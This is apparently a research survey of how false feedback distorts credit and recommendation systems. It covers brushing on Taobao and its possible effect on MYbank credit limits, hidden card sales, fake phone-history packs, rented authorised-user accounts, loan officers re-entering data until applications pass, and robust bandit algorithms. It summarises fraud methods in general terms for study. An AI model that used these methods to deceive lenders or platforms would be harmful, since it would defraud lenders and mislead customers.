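The researchers conclude that lenders can detect manipulated ratings. But many of these occasional reviewers must be honest tourists or diners who rarely write reviews. They also affect a rating most when a restaurant has few reviews, and the link between ratings and debt was weaker for such restaurants anyway. Lenders may therefore distrust any rating based on few reviews, without recognising fake ones. Either way, an extra half point seems less likely to sway a bank if it comes from a few unknown accounts rather than hundreds of established reviewers.

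### Loans based on marketplace records

Banks may consult ratings informally, but some online lenders feed marketplace records directly into their scoring software. MYbank, a Chinese online bank, belongs to Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, which owns the marketplace Taobao. *The Big Tech Lending Model* (Liu, Lu and Xiong, 2022) reports that MYbank had lent to 35 million small businesses by 2020. More than 98 percent of the loans in the study required no collateral. The average interest rate was 14.6 percent a year, compared with 8.5 percent on similar loans from a conventional bank.

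*Fintech and Firm Selection* (Huang, Li and Shan, 2018) describes how Ant scored merchants on Taobao in 2014 and 2015. The software combined sales, payment and credit records into a score, typically between 380 and 680, and updated it as soon as new data arrived. Recent sales mattered most. The score also correlated strongly with a merchant's customer ratings and market share. Ant offered credit automatically, without an application, and merchants with scores above 480 were much more likely to receive an offer.

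The researchers compared merchants with scores on either side of 480 and found that those who received credit increased their market share about 7 percent faster. This creates a feedback loop in which higher sales raise the score, a higher score brings credit, and credit brings more sales. Fake sales could therefore help produce real ones, as a false popularity figure can in a recommender.

Ratings and sales records may continue to affect a borrower's credit after the first offer. Bank of Nanjing's *授信及借款协议* (2024), a loan agreement for MYbank's merchant loans, allows the lender to raise, reduce or freeze a borrower's limit as its assessment of the borrower's credit and ability to repay changes. Other banks may also rely on MYbank's assessment. The conventional bank that Liu and colleagues studied helped fund MYbank's loans and normally followed MYbank's recommendations on limits and interest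 rates.

### Could brushing raise a credit limit?

A merchant who sells $4,000 of goods a month could raise recorded sales by a quarter, to $5,000, by adding 50 fake orders of $20 each. Digital Commerce 360 reports that Chinese sellers typically paid workers about 50 cents per fake order, so the merchant would pay about $25 in commissions, plus the cost of sending empty parcels. On Taobao, the average credit line was about 90 percent of average monthly sales. If limits rise in proportion to sales, the merchant could then borrow about $900 more.

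This calculation is only an illustration, because Ant's formula is secret. Most brushing may also be too small to have much effect on a score based on the value of sales. An Alibaba executive quoted by Digital Commerce 360 said the company found 1.2 million sellers with 500 million fake transactions worth 10 billion yuan in 2013. That is an average of about 420 fake orders per seller, but only 20 yuan per order and about 700 yuan per seller a month. The average merchant in the lending data sold about 46,000 yuan a month. Typical brushing would therefore inflate the number of orders far more than their value. A new shop with few real sales could benefit more, and half of the brushing sellers that Xu, Liu and colleagues identified had opened within the previous 18 months.

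Merchants couldn't see their scores and didn't know about the cutoff at 480, so they couldn't buy just enough fake sales to cross it. Huang and colleagues found no unusual cluster of merchants just above the cutoff. The lack of a cluster doesn't rule out brushing, because a seller who brushes to move up in Taobao's search results may also raise their credit score unintentionally.

Ant can also check sales against other records. Its payment system, Alipay, handles merchants' transactions, so refunds to the supposed customers could reveal a brushing scheme, although sellers can send the refunds through another channel. Borrowers also have a reason to stay honest, since they can lose access to the platform if they default.

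Repayment records provide some evidence that false sales are not leading MYbank to approve large numbers of borrowers who cannot repay, since its overdue rates should otherwise be higher. In the data of Liu and colleagues, 2.6 percent of MYbank's loans were at least 30 days overdue at some point, compared with 1.6 percent of the conventional bank's regular loans. Among borrowers who had already repaid a loan from the same programme, the rate was 1.2 percent. But a merchant who uses brushing to get a larger loan and then repays it on time would not raise these rates.

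No known court case or study documents a merchant who raised a loan limit by brushing. Huanqiu's *上海破获一起特大“刷单+套现”案,犯罪团伙通吃上下游* describes the nearest case, in which Shanghai prosecutors charged nine people over a scheme involving more than 1.4 billion yuan. A gang combined brushing with illegal cash-outs, in which someone pays for a sham order with credit meant for purchases and gets the money back as cash. The owner of a home-decoration shop told investigators that the shop had turned to brushing because meeting a platform's sales target brought subsidies and protected its ranking. The case connects fake orders with credit, but it isn't an example of a merchant misleading a lender about sales to get a larger business loan.

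Sixth Tone's *In Judicial First, Man Imprisoned for Fake Taobao Reviews* reports the first criminal conviction for brushing on Taobao. A man was sentenced to five years and nine months in prison for producing fake transactions and reviews for merchants.

The lack of cases doesn't prove that this kind of fraud is rare. Nobody has much reason to investigate a merchant who repays, and a default looks like any other bad loan unless the lender examines the merchant's old orders.

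### From a fake review to a loan

The evidence for each link comes from different businesses, often on different platforms.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bought reviews raise ratings | The average of new reviews on Amazon rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars during campaigns | Measured |
| A higher displayed rating brings customers | Luca on restaurant revenue | Measured |
| A higher displayed rating improves loan terms | Huang on SBA loans | Measured, but the size is uncertain |
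| Lenders read the ratings themselves | Larger effects for distant lenders; informal remarks by bankers | Inferred |
| A bought half star improves loan terms | No direct test; Derrien and colleagues found little effect on debt where occasional reviewers had moved the rating | Inferred |
| Higher sales raise a merchant's credit score | Huang and colleagues on Taobao merchants | Measured as a correlation |
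| Brushing raises a credit limit | The lender's use of sales records; no documented case | Inferred |

A typical buyer of reviews would gain less than the $500 saving, even if a bought half star worked as well as an earned one. For a business with 40 reviews averaging 3.6 stars, three fake five-star reviews raise the average to about 3.7, but the displayed rating stays at 3.5. Displayed ratings are rounded to the nearest half star, so an increase of 0.1 stars changes the display for only about one business in five. If lenders and customers respond only to the displayed stars, the average first-year saving on a $200,000 loan is closer to $100.

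A direct test would follow the loans of businesses known to have bought reviews. Researchers could start with the businesses Yelp caught in its sting, whose names they could match with SBA records as Huang did.

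## How do borrowers, loan officers and banks distort credit records?

Besides outside data such as reviews and marketplace sales, lenders use records produced by parties with a stake in the loan, such as a borrower's repayments, the figures a loan officer enters and the ratings that other banks report. Researchers have found that borrowers, loan officers and banks all distort these records. They detected this mainly by looking for abrupt changes at the date or threshold where the incentives changed.

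### Merchants who hide sales after borrowing

A merchant who repays a loan with a share of sales has a reason to make those sales look small. One of India's largest payment companies lends on these terms to some of the shops it supplies with card terminals, keeping part of every payment until the merchant has repaid. Because the company collects before the merchant can spend the money, default ought to be difficult.

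Kumar Rishabh and Jorma Schäublin studied the company's loans from October 2017 to November 2018 and summarised their results in the World Bank's *Payment fintechs' debt enforcement technology*. The average loan was about 38,000 rupees ($550) at 2 percent interest a month. Merchants typically had about 4,000 rupees a day in sales through the terminal and needed about four months to repay. In about 31 percent of the loans, the merchant defaulted or ran more than 30 days behind the schedule implied by their earlier sales.

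The researchers compared each merchant's daily sales with that merchant's average before the loan. Among merchants who had borrowed from the company before and whose new loan went badly, recorded sales fell to 83 percent of that average on the day the money arrived, 17.8 percent below what they should have been. Merchants who repaid normally showed no such fall.

The sudden fall most likely happened because merchants asked customers to pay in cash. In the spring of 2018, some Indian districts ran short of cash, which made it harder for customers to agree, and Rishabh and Schäublin found no sudden fall in those districts. Bad luck doesn't explain the timing well, because illnesses and lost customers affect different shops on different days, so average sales should decline gradually.

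The main comparison has a weakness that the cash shortage helps address. When repayments are a share of sales, a loan often goes badly because recorded sales are low after it. Selecting the bad loans therefore also selects merchants with low sales, whose average could be somewhat lower from the first day even if nobody hid anything. But that lower average should also appear in districts short of cash. No fall appeared there, which suggests that merchants were hiding sales, unless those districts had too few loans for a fall to show.

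Merchants also varied a lot around the average. Suppose a merchant owes 40,000 rupees including interest, and the company keeps a tenth of sales. With sales of 4,000 rupees a day, the merchant repays in 100 days. If sales are 17.8 percent lower, repayment takes about 122 days, which isn't late enough to count as a bad loan. So some merchants must have hidden far more sales than the average, or sales must have kept falling after the first day.

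Repeat borrowers showed no sudden fall on their first loans. Rishabh and Schäublin think merchants learn to get around the deductions. Selection could also contribute, since a merchant who hid sales during the first loan would probably not have received a second.

In the lender's records, the shop appears to have lost a sixth of its sales as soon as it borrowed. Software trained on these records can't distinguish a merchant in trouble from one that is taking more payments in cash. It might start refusing honest shops in trades where customers can easily pay cash, and if it reassesses the same merchant, it will start from sales figures that are too low. The researchers measured the fall in recorded sales but not these later effects.

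*Fintech Financial Frictions* (2023) reports a similar pattern at another large payment processor. Eight months after taking an offer of financing, businesses put 16 percent less through the processor than similar businesses that hadn't taken one. Hiding sales explains only part of this gap. The borrowers would have done worse even without the loan, because businesses that expect poor sales have the most to gain from payments that shrink with sales. Two natural experiments suggested that both problems are smaller when businesses also rely on the processor for other services, such as keeping track of stock. A business that moves sales elsewhere loses some of the benefit of those services.

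### Invented and rented histories

Some borrowers falsify the history that lenders check before making a loan. Deccan Herald, summarising an investigation by The Indian Express, describes "information packs" sold on the messaging app Telegram for 300 rupees. A pack contains false identity documents and invented messages, contacts and photographs, which make an empty phone look as if somebody has used it for years. Borrowers use the packs to deceive loan apps that read this data, and usually obtain between 5,000 and 20,000 rupees.

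The apps are themselves fraudulent. They charge high interest and harass borrowers who fall behind, often by sending abusive messages to everyone in the borrower's contact list. An invented list also protects the borrower's family and friends. Most of these apps can't check an identity number against the national registry, so the trade is poor evidence of what would get past a regulated bank.

In the United States, people can pay to have a stranger's genuine credit history added to their own record. A card holder can name an *authorised user*, who may spend on the card without being liable for the debt. Many authorised users are spouses, but credit records don't show which ones, so scoring models have traditionally treated authorised-user accounts like the applicant's own. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes how "credit repair" companies exploit this by charging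 a fee to add an applicant, in name only, to a stranger's old and well-kept account. The applicant's record improves, but the applicant is no more likely to repay than before.

Ignoring authorised-user accounts hardly changes a scoring model's overall accuracy, but it makes the model significantly less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own, who have little other credit history.

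Borrowers can also escape a bad credit history. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports that in Kenya, where many people borrow by phone, some respond to debts by changing the SIM card that identifies them or by borrowing elsewhere. Default rates on digital loans there have been as high as 40 percent. Evasion is unlikely to be the only reason, since critics accuse lenders of charging more than 100 percent a year.

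### Loan officers who try again

Banks can try to prevent favouritism by taking the decision away from the loan officer and relying only on *hard information*, facts such as income and debts that someone could in principle verify. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a large European bank that did this for consumer loans, using data on 242,011 applications at more than 1,000 branches between May 2008 and June 2010.

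The officer entered the applicant's details, and the bank's software combined them with an outside credit score and any existing records into a rating from 1 (best) to 24. If the rating was worse than a cut-off, the software rejected the application. The officer couldn't overrule the rejection but could change an entry and run the scoring again. Officers ran the scoring 442,255 times, an average of 1.83 times per application.

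The loan officers had good reason to keep trying. Their bonuses, which could reach 25 percent of salary, depended on the number, size and terms of their loans but not on whether customers repaid. Getting a loan approved was worth about 20 times as much to an officer as improving its rating by one step. The bank also ranked its officers at least once a week.

For example, in May 2009 a loan officer entered a €4,000 loan request for a customer with €23,000 of debts and a monthly income of €1,900. The software rejected ratings above 11, and this application got a 12. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced a passing rating of 11. The officer, perhaps uneasy, then rejected the application by hand and entered debts of €19,000, but the software rejected that version. The officer finally changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

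The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt to score each application, but one risk management system, which most officers didn't know about, stored every attempt. Berg and colleagues used those records to see where officers tried hardest. In 2008, when the cut-off was 14, officers ran applications that first scored 14 through the software 2.09 times on average, and those that first scored 15, and so just failed, 3.23 times.

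In January 2009, the bank grew worried about the economy and tightened the cut-off to 11, but it left the officers' targets unchanged. The jump in attempts moved with the cut-off, which careless typing would not explain. Applications with a first score of 11 now averaged 1.93 attempts, and those with a 12 averaged 2.76.

The log also records which entries they changed. Between the first and last attempts, the rating improved by an average of 0.6 steps when the first attempt had failed, compared with 0.02 when it had passed. Almost all of the improvement came from the part of the score that covers income, costs, assets and debts. The outside credit score and the customer's account history, which officers had little power to change, hardly moved.

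Changing an entry can be honest, for example when a customer remembers a savings account or finds a payslip. Such corrections should make ratings more accurate, but the loans with many attempts defaulted more often. The table shows the share that defaulted within 12 months.

| Loans | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All, before January 2009 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| Final rating of 14, before January 2009 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
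| All, from January 2009 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Final rating of 11, from January 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

Extra attempts significantly predicted default only at the cut-off rating. If the reason were that customers with messy finances take more attempts and default more often, extra attempts should have predicted default at every rating. In 2008, when a rating of 11 was safely good enough, loans rated 11 after many attempts were not significantly worse than the others. Defaults were also higher when the officer made the attempts in quick succession, and when the changes reduced debts and costs. An officer can remove a debt by not mentioning it, but needs a document to add income.

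The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), finds that manipulation was widespread and that officers with poor results did more of it towards the end of the year. It estimates that the manipulation lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

A company experiment supports the idea that loan officers' pay matters. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a lender that moved officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Those officers granted 31 percent more loans, the loans were 15 percent larger, and defaults rose by 28 percent. The officers had some discretion, so the extra defaults could come from lenient judgement as well as false entries.

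False entries also distort the data for the next scoring model. The customer in the example was officially recorded as owing €10,000. If that customer defaults, people who really owe €10,000 will look riskier than they are, and the next model will score them too harshly. The effect can be modest. If a third of the loans rated 11 took more than two attempts, the default rate for all loans with that rating would be about 8.6 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for those that took one or two.

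The officers lent to some people the bank would have refused. The results of those loans could have eased the problem of one-sided feedback, but the officers recorded them with the wrong figures.

### Banks that mark down their best customers

A bank that knows a borrower is reliable has an advantage over competitors that can't tell that borrower from a bad one. The bank can charge a little more than the loan's risk justifies, because the borrower has trouble getting a better offer elsewhere. A credit registry can reduce this profit by showing the bank's assessment of the borrower to other lenders.

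In Argentina, banks had to give the central bank a rating for every borrower, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Late payment largely determined ratings of 3 to 5. Banks used their own judgement to choose between 1 and 2, and the choice didn't affect how much capital they had to hold. Even so, borrowers rated 2 had a 21 percent chance of defaulting within six months, compared with 3.6 percent for those rated 1.

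Until 1998, the central bank shared these ratings with other lenders only if the borrower owed more than $200,000 in total or was already in serious arrears, because distributing the rest would have cost too much. CD-ROMs made distribution cheap, and in April 1998 the central bank announced that it would release the ratings of about 540,000 smaller borrowers. It did so in July.

*Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2016) concentrates on the three months from April to June, when a bank knew that others would soon see its ratings of smaller borrowers but couldn't yet see theirs. Any unusual rating changes in those months could not be a response to other banks' opinions. After July, a bank might change a rating because it had learned from another bank's opinion, and before April it had no competitors to mislead.

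A worsening economy could still have caused downgrades. The researchers therefore compared 389 borrowers who owed between $150,000 and $200,000 with 1,375 who owed between $200,000 and $250,000. Both groups faced much the same economy, but the larger borrowers' ratings were already public.

Among borrowers with only one bank, 3.5 percent of those below the threshold dropped from 1 to 2 during the three months, compared with a quarter of a percent of those above it. Local banks, which tend to know their customers best, accounted for the difference. They were more likely to downgrade small firms than large ones, especially where competition for customers was strong. The unusual downgrades stopped after July.

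Banks did the opposite with weak borrowers and upgraded their ratings. If several banks lend to a struggling firm and one of them publishes a bad rating, the others may rush to call in their loans, causing the firm to fail and leaving nobody repaid. Banks were 8.9 percentage points more likely to upgrade a borrower from 2 to 1 if the borrower was below the threshold and had several lenders. The usual upgrade rate for such borrowers had been about 16 percent. All kinds of banks did this, since a local bank has no more to fear from a run than a foreign one. Banks did not make these upgrades when a weak borrower had only one lender, which made a run impossible.

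The ratings predicted default less accurately after banks revised them. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that banks were correcting old ratings before anyone saw them, since corrections should have improved the predictions. Among borrowers with a single lender, those rated 2 became safer on average because good firms had been moved into that group. Among borrowers with several lenders, those rated 1 became riskier.

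The samples are small, though. Only about 134 of the borrowers below the threshold had a single bank, so 3.5 percent of them is roughly five firms. The stronger evidence for manipulation is that good and weak borrowers moved in opposite directions, and only where the bank stood to gain. The wider effects of the manipulation are harder to establish from so few firms.

Sharing the ratings helped some borrowers. Firms with one bank and a rating of 1 moved some of their borrowing from local banks to foreign ones, which had previously been unable to judge them. But firms that their own banks had downgraded found new lenders less often, got less credit from foreign banks and became more dependent on local ones, which is the result a bank would want from downgrading them.

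Borrowers may have been strategic too. Before the reform, more of them owed just over $200,000 than just under it, and Giannetti and colleagues suggest that some borrowed extra so that other lenders could see their rating.

### What identity and document checks would miss

An identity check would expose an information pack from Telegram, but it would do little about the behaviour in the studies from India, Europe and Argentina, where the borrowers were real and the problem was what somebody recorded about them.

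| Who distorts the record | What they supply | Who bears the loss | What the checks miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant with a sales-linked loan | Card sales, which determine repayments | The lender, and perhaps similar merchants who are honest | Sales that customers paid for in cash |
| Loan officer paid by volume | The applicant's income, costs, assets and debts | The bank, and customers with more debt than they can carry | Debts that the officer left out |
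| Bank that reports to a registry | Its opinion of a borrower | Good borrowers who get no better offers; lenders who trust an inflated rating | A false opinion, which no document can disprove |

The European bank required officers to file a copy of the customer's identity card and a salary certificate, and it later inspected a random sample of the files. A salary certificate proves what a customer earns, but a file with no loan statements looks the same whether the customer has no other debts or the officer ignored them.

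Who bears the loss also affects who looks for manipulation. The Indian payment company loses money when merchants hide sales, so it has a strong reason to investigate. At the European bank, the loan officer collected a fee and a separate department took over the loan, and the risk managers had rarely opened the log that recorded every attempt. In Argentina, a bank that misreported a good customer lost nothing. The central bank audited a random sample of each bank's loans every month, but banks marked some borrowers down and others up, so it wouldn't have seen ratings drift in one direction.

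### Machine-learned credit models in 2025 and 2026

The studies from India, Europe and Argentina all use data from before 2020, and the researchers needed unusual access to a lender's or regulator's records. Recent reports mostly concern forged documents, which generative AI has made easier to produce. Martin's *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents* (October 2026) reports a survey of 1,018 people, in which people most often used AI on bank statements, employment documents and payslips. Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) applies a similar figure to borrowers, a much smaller group than Australians in general. Both figures are self-reported and don't show how many people got a loan they would otherwise have been refused.

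Experian's fraud chief called documents forged with AI "near impossible" to detect (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Experian's fraud chief says AI documents 'near impossible' to detect*). Experian sells fraud checks to lenders, so it benefits from their alarm. Two Australian mortgage broker groups told brokers to verify information at its source instead of relying on what the client sends or on the lender's technology (*AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny*, 2026). This would expose a forged payslip, but it would reveal an undisclosed debt only if the source lists it.

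Some applicants may try to fool the scoring model itself. PYMNTS's *Banks Are Falling for Deepfake Borrowers* (2026) describes machine-generated applicants designed to look perfect to automated credit systems. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) calls deliberate manipulation of inputs a growing and neglected risk in online lending between individuals, and tests how well models withstand it. The test measures how an attack could affect a model, but not how often real borrowers attempt one. Nothing from these two years matches the European bank's log, in which researchers could see people change an application until it passed.

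Machine learning also lets a lender's own staff change a decision without touching the applicant's data. Developers can usually train many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) shows on four public datasets that someone choosing among such models can change the prediction for any individual. Two of the datasets concern credit, one with about 10,000 home-equity loan applications and the other with 1,000 applicants to a German bank. Every substitute model stayed within 1 percent of the original on a standard measure of error, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the substitution.

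This is a demonstration, and no lender is known to have done it. It resembles what the European loan officers did, except that the insider tries different models instead of different debts. A log of every change to an application wouldn't reveal it, because the application stays the same.

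## Can a learning algorithm limit what false feedback achieves?

A platform often can't tell which ratings or clicks are false, but it can use a learning algorithm that limits the effect of a few false ones. Click-based estimates can limit their effect on the price of an advertisement, and bandit algorithms can limit their effect on what a platform chooses, such as which restaurant a site recommends. Several common bandit algorithms withstand sellers who can alter only their own feedback, and the proof by Feng and colleagues shows how much such sellers can gain.

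### A boost that wears off

Suppose a site sends each visitor to one of two restaurants, and the visitor then gives it a thumbs up (1) or a thumbs down (0). One restaurant pleases 60 percent of its diners and the other 50 percent. The owner of the worse one can afford enough free desserts to turn 100 thumbs down into thumbs up.

Over n recommendations, those 100 extra thumbs up raise the restaurant's average by 100/n. After 200 recommendations the average is 0.5 too high, so the restaurant looks perfect. After 1,000 it is 0.1 too high, just enough to close the gap between the two restaurants, and after 10,000 it is only 0.01 too high. The boost gets the restaurant more recommendations, but these bring in honest ratings that dilute it.

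The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, is the method mentioned earlier that gives restaurants with few ratings a bonus. It recommends the restaurant with the highest score, where the score is

average rating + 3σ × √(ln T ÷ n)

The second part is the bonus. The table defines these symbols and two others that the guarantee needs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of times the site has recommended this restaurant so far | Grows over time |
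| T | Total number of recommendations the site will make | 1,000,000 |
| ln T | Natural logarithm of T | 13.8 |
| σ | How widely single ratings vary around the restaurant's true average | 0.5, enough for any ratings between 0 and 1 |
| Δ | True average of the best restaurant minus that of this one | 0.1 |
| B | Manipulation budget, the total amount by which this restaurant can alter its ratings | 100 |

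With these values, the bonus is about 5.6 ÷ √n, or 0.56 after 100 recommendations and 0.056 after 10,000. In general, a boost of B offsets a gap of Δ for about B/Δ recommendations.

Feng and colleagues prove that, however an inferior restaurant uses its budget, UCB will recommend it on average at most

max(3B/Δ, 81σ² ln T/Δ²) + 3

times, where "max" means the larger of the two terms. The first term is the effect of the budget, and here it is 3 × 100 ÷ 0.1 = 3,000. The second covers the recommendations UCB may need to tell the restaurants apart even if everyone is honest, and here it is 81 × 0.25 × 13.8 ÷ 0.01, or about 28,000. The guarantee is therefore about 28,000 recommendations out of a million, the same as with no manipulation at all. The budget begins to matter only above about 930 altered ratings.

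This is an upper bound, and the usual result should be much better. If every restaurant's ratings matched its true average exactly, the UCB formula would give the worse restaurant about 2,800 recommendations without the boost and 4,500 with it. The 100 altered ratings would produce about 1,700 extra recommendations and leave about 170 more diners disappointed. The increase exceeds the 1,000 recommendations from the simple calculation because the boost adds to the newcomer's bonus.

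The ceiling applies to each inferior restaurant separately. With 36 inferior restaurants, each 0.1 below the best, the ceilings add up to more than a million, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The guarantee becomes useful again if the site makes many more recommendations or if most of the restaurants are clearly worse, because the second term shrinks with the square of the gap.

Feng and colleagues prove similar limits for two other common methods, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. ε-greedy picks an option at random in a shrinking share of rounds and otherwise picks the one with the best average. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each option at random and picks the option with the highest value. In simulations with three options and 10,000 rounds, the loss under all three methods grew roughly in proportion to the total budget, and Thompson sampling did best.

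### Why a seller should spend everything at once

Under UCB, a restaurant gets the most recommendations if it spends its whole budget to inflate its rating the first time the site recommends it. When ratings have a maximum, it should instead raise every rating to the maximum until the budget runs out. Feng and colleagues prove that this is the best strategy whatever the competitors do.

An altered rating stays in the average permanently, so after the same number of recommendations, a restaurant that has already used its whole budget has at least as high a score as one that still has some left.

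Spending early is at least as good for the restaurant as waiting for the competition to weaken, although it has a drawback. The restaurant quickly gets many recommendations, which use up its newcomer's bonus and dilute its boost while its competitors still have large bonuses. The proof compares two versions of the same market with the same luck, one where the restaurant spends early and one where it waits. Either the restaurant gets more recommendations by spending early, or each competitor has had the same number in both versions. In the second case, the early spender faces the same competition with a higher score, so it can't do worse.

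Amazon sellers who buy reviews only partly follow the strategy of spending everything at once when a product launches. Their campaigns are short, but most start months after the product goes on sale, perhaps because the sellers want profit rather than as many recommendations as possible.

### When rivals can lower the best option's ratings

The guarantee holds only if nobody can make the best restaurant look worse. Suppose a rival can make every rating of the best restaurant a thumbs down. After about 120 visits, its average rating is 0 and its bonus has fallen to about 0.5. The other restaurant's score is slightly above 0.5, so UCB never recommends the best one again within the million recommendations.

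About 70 of those 120 diners would otherwise have given a thumbs up. By altering these ratings, the rival disappoints about 100,000 diners who would have liked the better restaurant. A restaurant that alters 100 of its own ratings disappoints about 170 diners.

A real saboteur would rarely control every rating. If genuine diners supply half of them, the best restaurant's average falls only to 0.3, and burying it takes about 370 false ratings out of 740, which is still a small number compared with the damage.

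The attack works because false criticism, like a lender's refusal of a sound borrower, cuts off the feedback that would disprove it.

The number of false ratings this attack needs grows only with ln T, where T is the number of recommendations. If the site makes a billion recommendations instead of a million, the saboteur needs about 1.5 times as many false ratings but can do a thousand times as much damage. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that false feedback on this scale can defeat both UCB and ε-greedy.

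### Repairs and what they cost

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, allow an attacker to alter the feedback of any option. They measure the total corruption, C, by adding up the largest change the attacker makes in each round.

The starting point is a method that tries all options in turn and permanently drops one as soon as its plausible range of averages lies entirely below another's. An attacker can make this method drop the best option by corrupting the first few rounds. The simplest repair is to widen each range by C/n, where C is the most the attacker can change the feedback in total and n is the number of times the site has tried the option. With C = 100, an option tried 1,000 times gets an extra margin of 0.1, enough to cover the worst the attacker can have done to its average. But the site has to know C in advance, and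 the wider ranges make it keep trying bad options for longer, even when nobody attacks.

If C is unknown, the site can run several copies of the method side by side, about 20 for a million rounds. It uses the first about half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. The tenth is used about once in 1,024 rounds, so if an attacker corrupts 1,000 rounds, only about one of them affects that copy. It learns slowly but from almost clean data, and when it drops an option, all the copies used more often must drop it too.

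Until then, the faster copies can keep making the same mistake. The guaranteed limit on losses therefore multiplies the corruption by the number of options, K, and by the sum of 1/gap over the worse options, where each gap is how far an option falls below the best. With 1,000 corrupted rounds and ten options, nine of them 0.1 worse than the best, the limit is about 900,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. An algorithm that chose wrongly in every one of a million rounds would lose only 100,000.

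*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents an algorithm, BARBAR, that reduces the loss from corruption to about K × C, or 10,000 in the same example. BARBAR never drops an option permanently. It works in periods of increasing length and tries each option less often the worse it looked in the previous period. Older data have no direct effect, so an option that looked bad because of an attack gets another chance.

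BARBAR's protection slows learning even when nobody attacks, at least with the constants in the proof. In the example with two restaurants, if the site accepts a 1 percent chance that the guarantee fails, BARBAR recommends both about equally often for all million rounds, so the worse restaurant gets about 500,000 recommendations, compared with UCB's ceiling of 28,000. A site could choose smaller constants and learn faster, but the proof would no longer apply.

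No algorithm can prevent all loss from false feedback. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of two options, one that always works and one that never does. If an attacker makes them look identical for the first C rounds, any algorithm can only guess and will choose wrongly about C/2 times.

### Rankings with fake users

Online shops rank many products, and customers mostly look at the top few. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) models customers who look down the list from the top, click the first product they like and then stop, though some may give up before finding one. Fake users can click anything or nothing, and the shop can't tell them from real ones.

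In the simplest example, real customers look only at the top product. They always click product one when they see it, and they click product two half the times they see it. The seller of product two sends fake users in two waves. The first wave clicks on nothing, which ruins both products' records. The second wave clicks product two whenever it is on top and never clicks product one.

When the fake users leave, UCB puts product two on top and keeps it there. The first wave also hurts product two, which the seller wants to promote. But its recorded click rate is then below its true rate, so real customers' clicks raise it. Real customers never see product one, so its record stays bad. For a million visitors, the two waves take about 760 fake users, if the formula uses natural logarithms.

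Golrezaei and colleagues propose two algorithms. FAR is for shops that can estimate the number of fake users, F, for example from past data. It compares products in pairs and ranks one permanently above another only when the difference is too large for F fake users to have caused. FORC is for shops that don't know F. Like the method of Lykouris and colleagues, it runs many copies at different speeds.

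The copies in FORC also exchange information. If a fast copy has ranked product six above product one, and a slower copy ranks them the other way, the fast copy now contains a contradiction and the shop discards that copy. Slow copies also use some of the fast copies' data, with a low weight, so that they don't take too long to rank the products.

Golrezaei and colleagues tested the algorithms on ten invented products, with 2 million customers who looked only at the first four places. About 20,000 early visitors were fake and promoted products six and seven. UCB soon settled on a ranking with these two in the top four and never recovered. FAR and FORC did worse than UCB at first because they required more evidence, but they eventually found the right order. FORC did better than FAR even though it wasn't given the number of fake users. The researchers expect all three algorithms to do better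 in easier cases, where the fake users arrive later or always click.

More recent methods are designed to avoid the penalty for caution. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ordinary average with one that is harder to distort. The algorithm randomly divides an item's past results into groups and records whether each group has more clicks than non-clicks. A false click changes a group's result only if it changes which of the two is more common.

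The share of groups with a majority of clicks isn't the same as the click rate, so the algorithm has to convert it. With groups of three, for example, an item with a click rate of 30 percent has a majority in only 21.6 percent of groups, because

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The algorithm reverses this calculation to get from 21.6 percent back to 30. In theory, it learns as fast as the best known ranking method when there is no manipulation, and manipulation adds a loss of about K × C.

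Ghaffari and colleagues tested the new algorithm on data from Yelp, the film site MovieLens and the music site LastFM. For Yelp, they took the 529 restaurants returned by a search for pizza in Philadelphia, converted their ratings into click rates and simulated 40,000 users. An attacker reversed all the feedback in up to 25 percent of the rounds, starting with the first. On Yelp and MovieLens, the new algorithm lost less than every competing algorithm whenever there was corruption. On LastFM, it did slightly worse than CascadeRAC, a method from *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025), when at least 20 percent of rounds were corrupted.

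The proof doesn't explain these results. If 5 percent of the 40,000 rounds are corrupt, C is 2,000, and 529 × 2,000 is more than a million, far above the largest possible loss in that many rounds. The evidence for the method at this scale therefore comes from the simulations, which used real restaurants but artificial clicks and an artificial attack.

### Sellers who misdescribe their products

Some recommenders choose an item for each user based on the items' descriptions. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies sellers who can lie in these descriptions but can't change how satisfied the customer is afterwards. There is no limit on how much the sellers can misreport, since lying is free.

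Standard algorithms fail in this model because every seller exaggerates to win each recommendation. All the products then look about equally good, and the system might as well choose at random. Algorithms designed for a limited amount of corruption also fail, because this model sets no limit on it.

The proposed remedy is to compare what each seller promised with what customers got. In the simpler version, the system already knows how much each feature matters to users, so it can calculate the satisfaction that a description implies. It adds up these promises over all n occasions on which it recommended the seller, and bans the seller permanently if the total exceeds the satisfaction it observed by more than

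2 × √(n × ln T)

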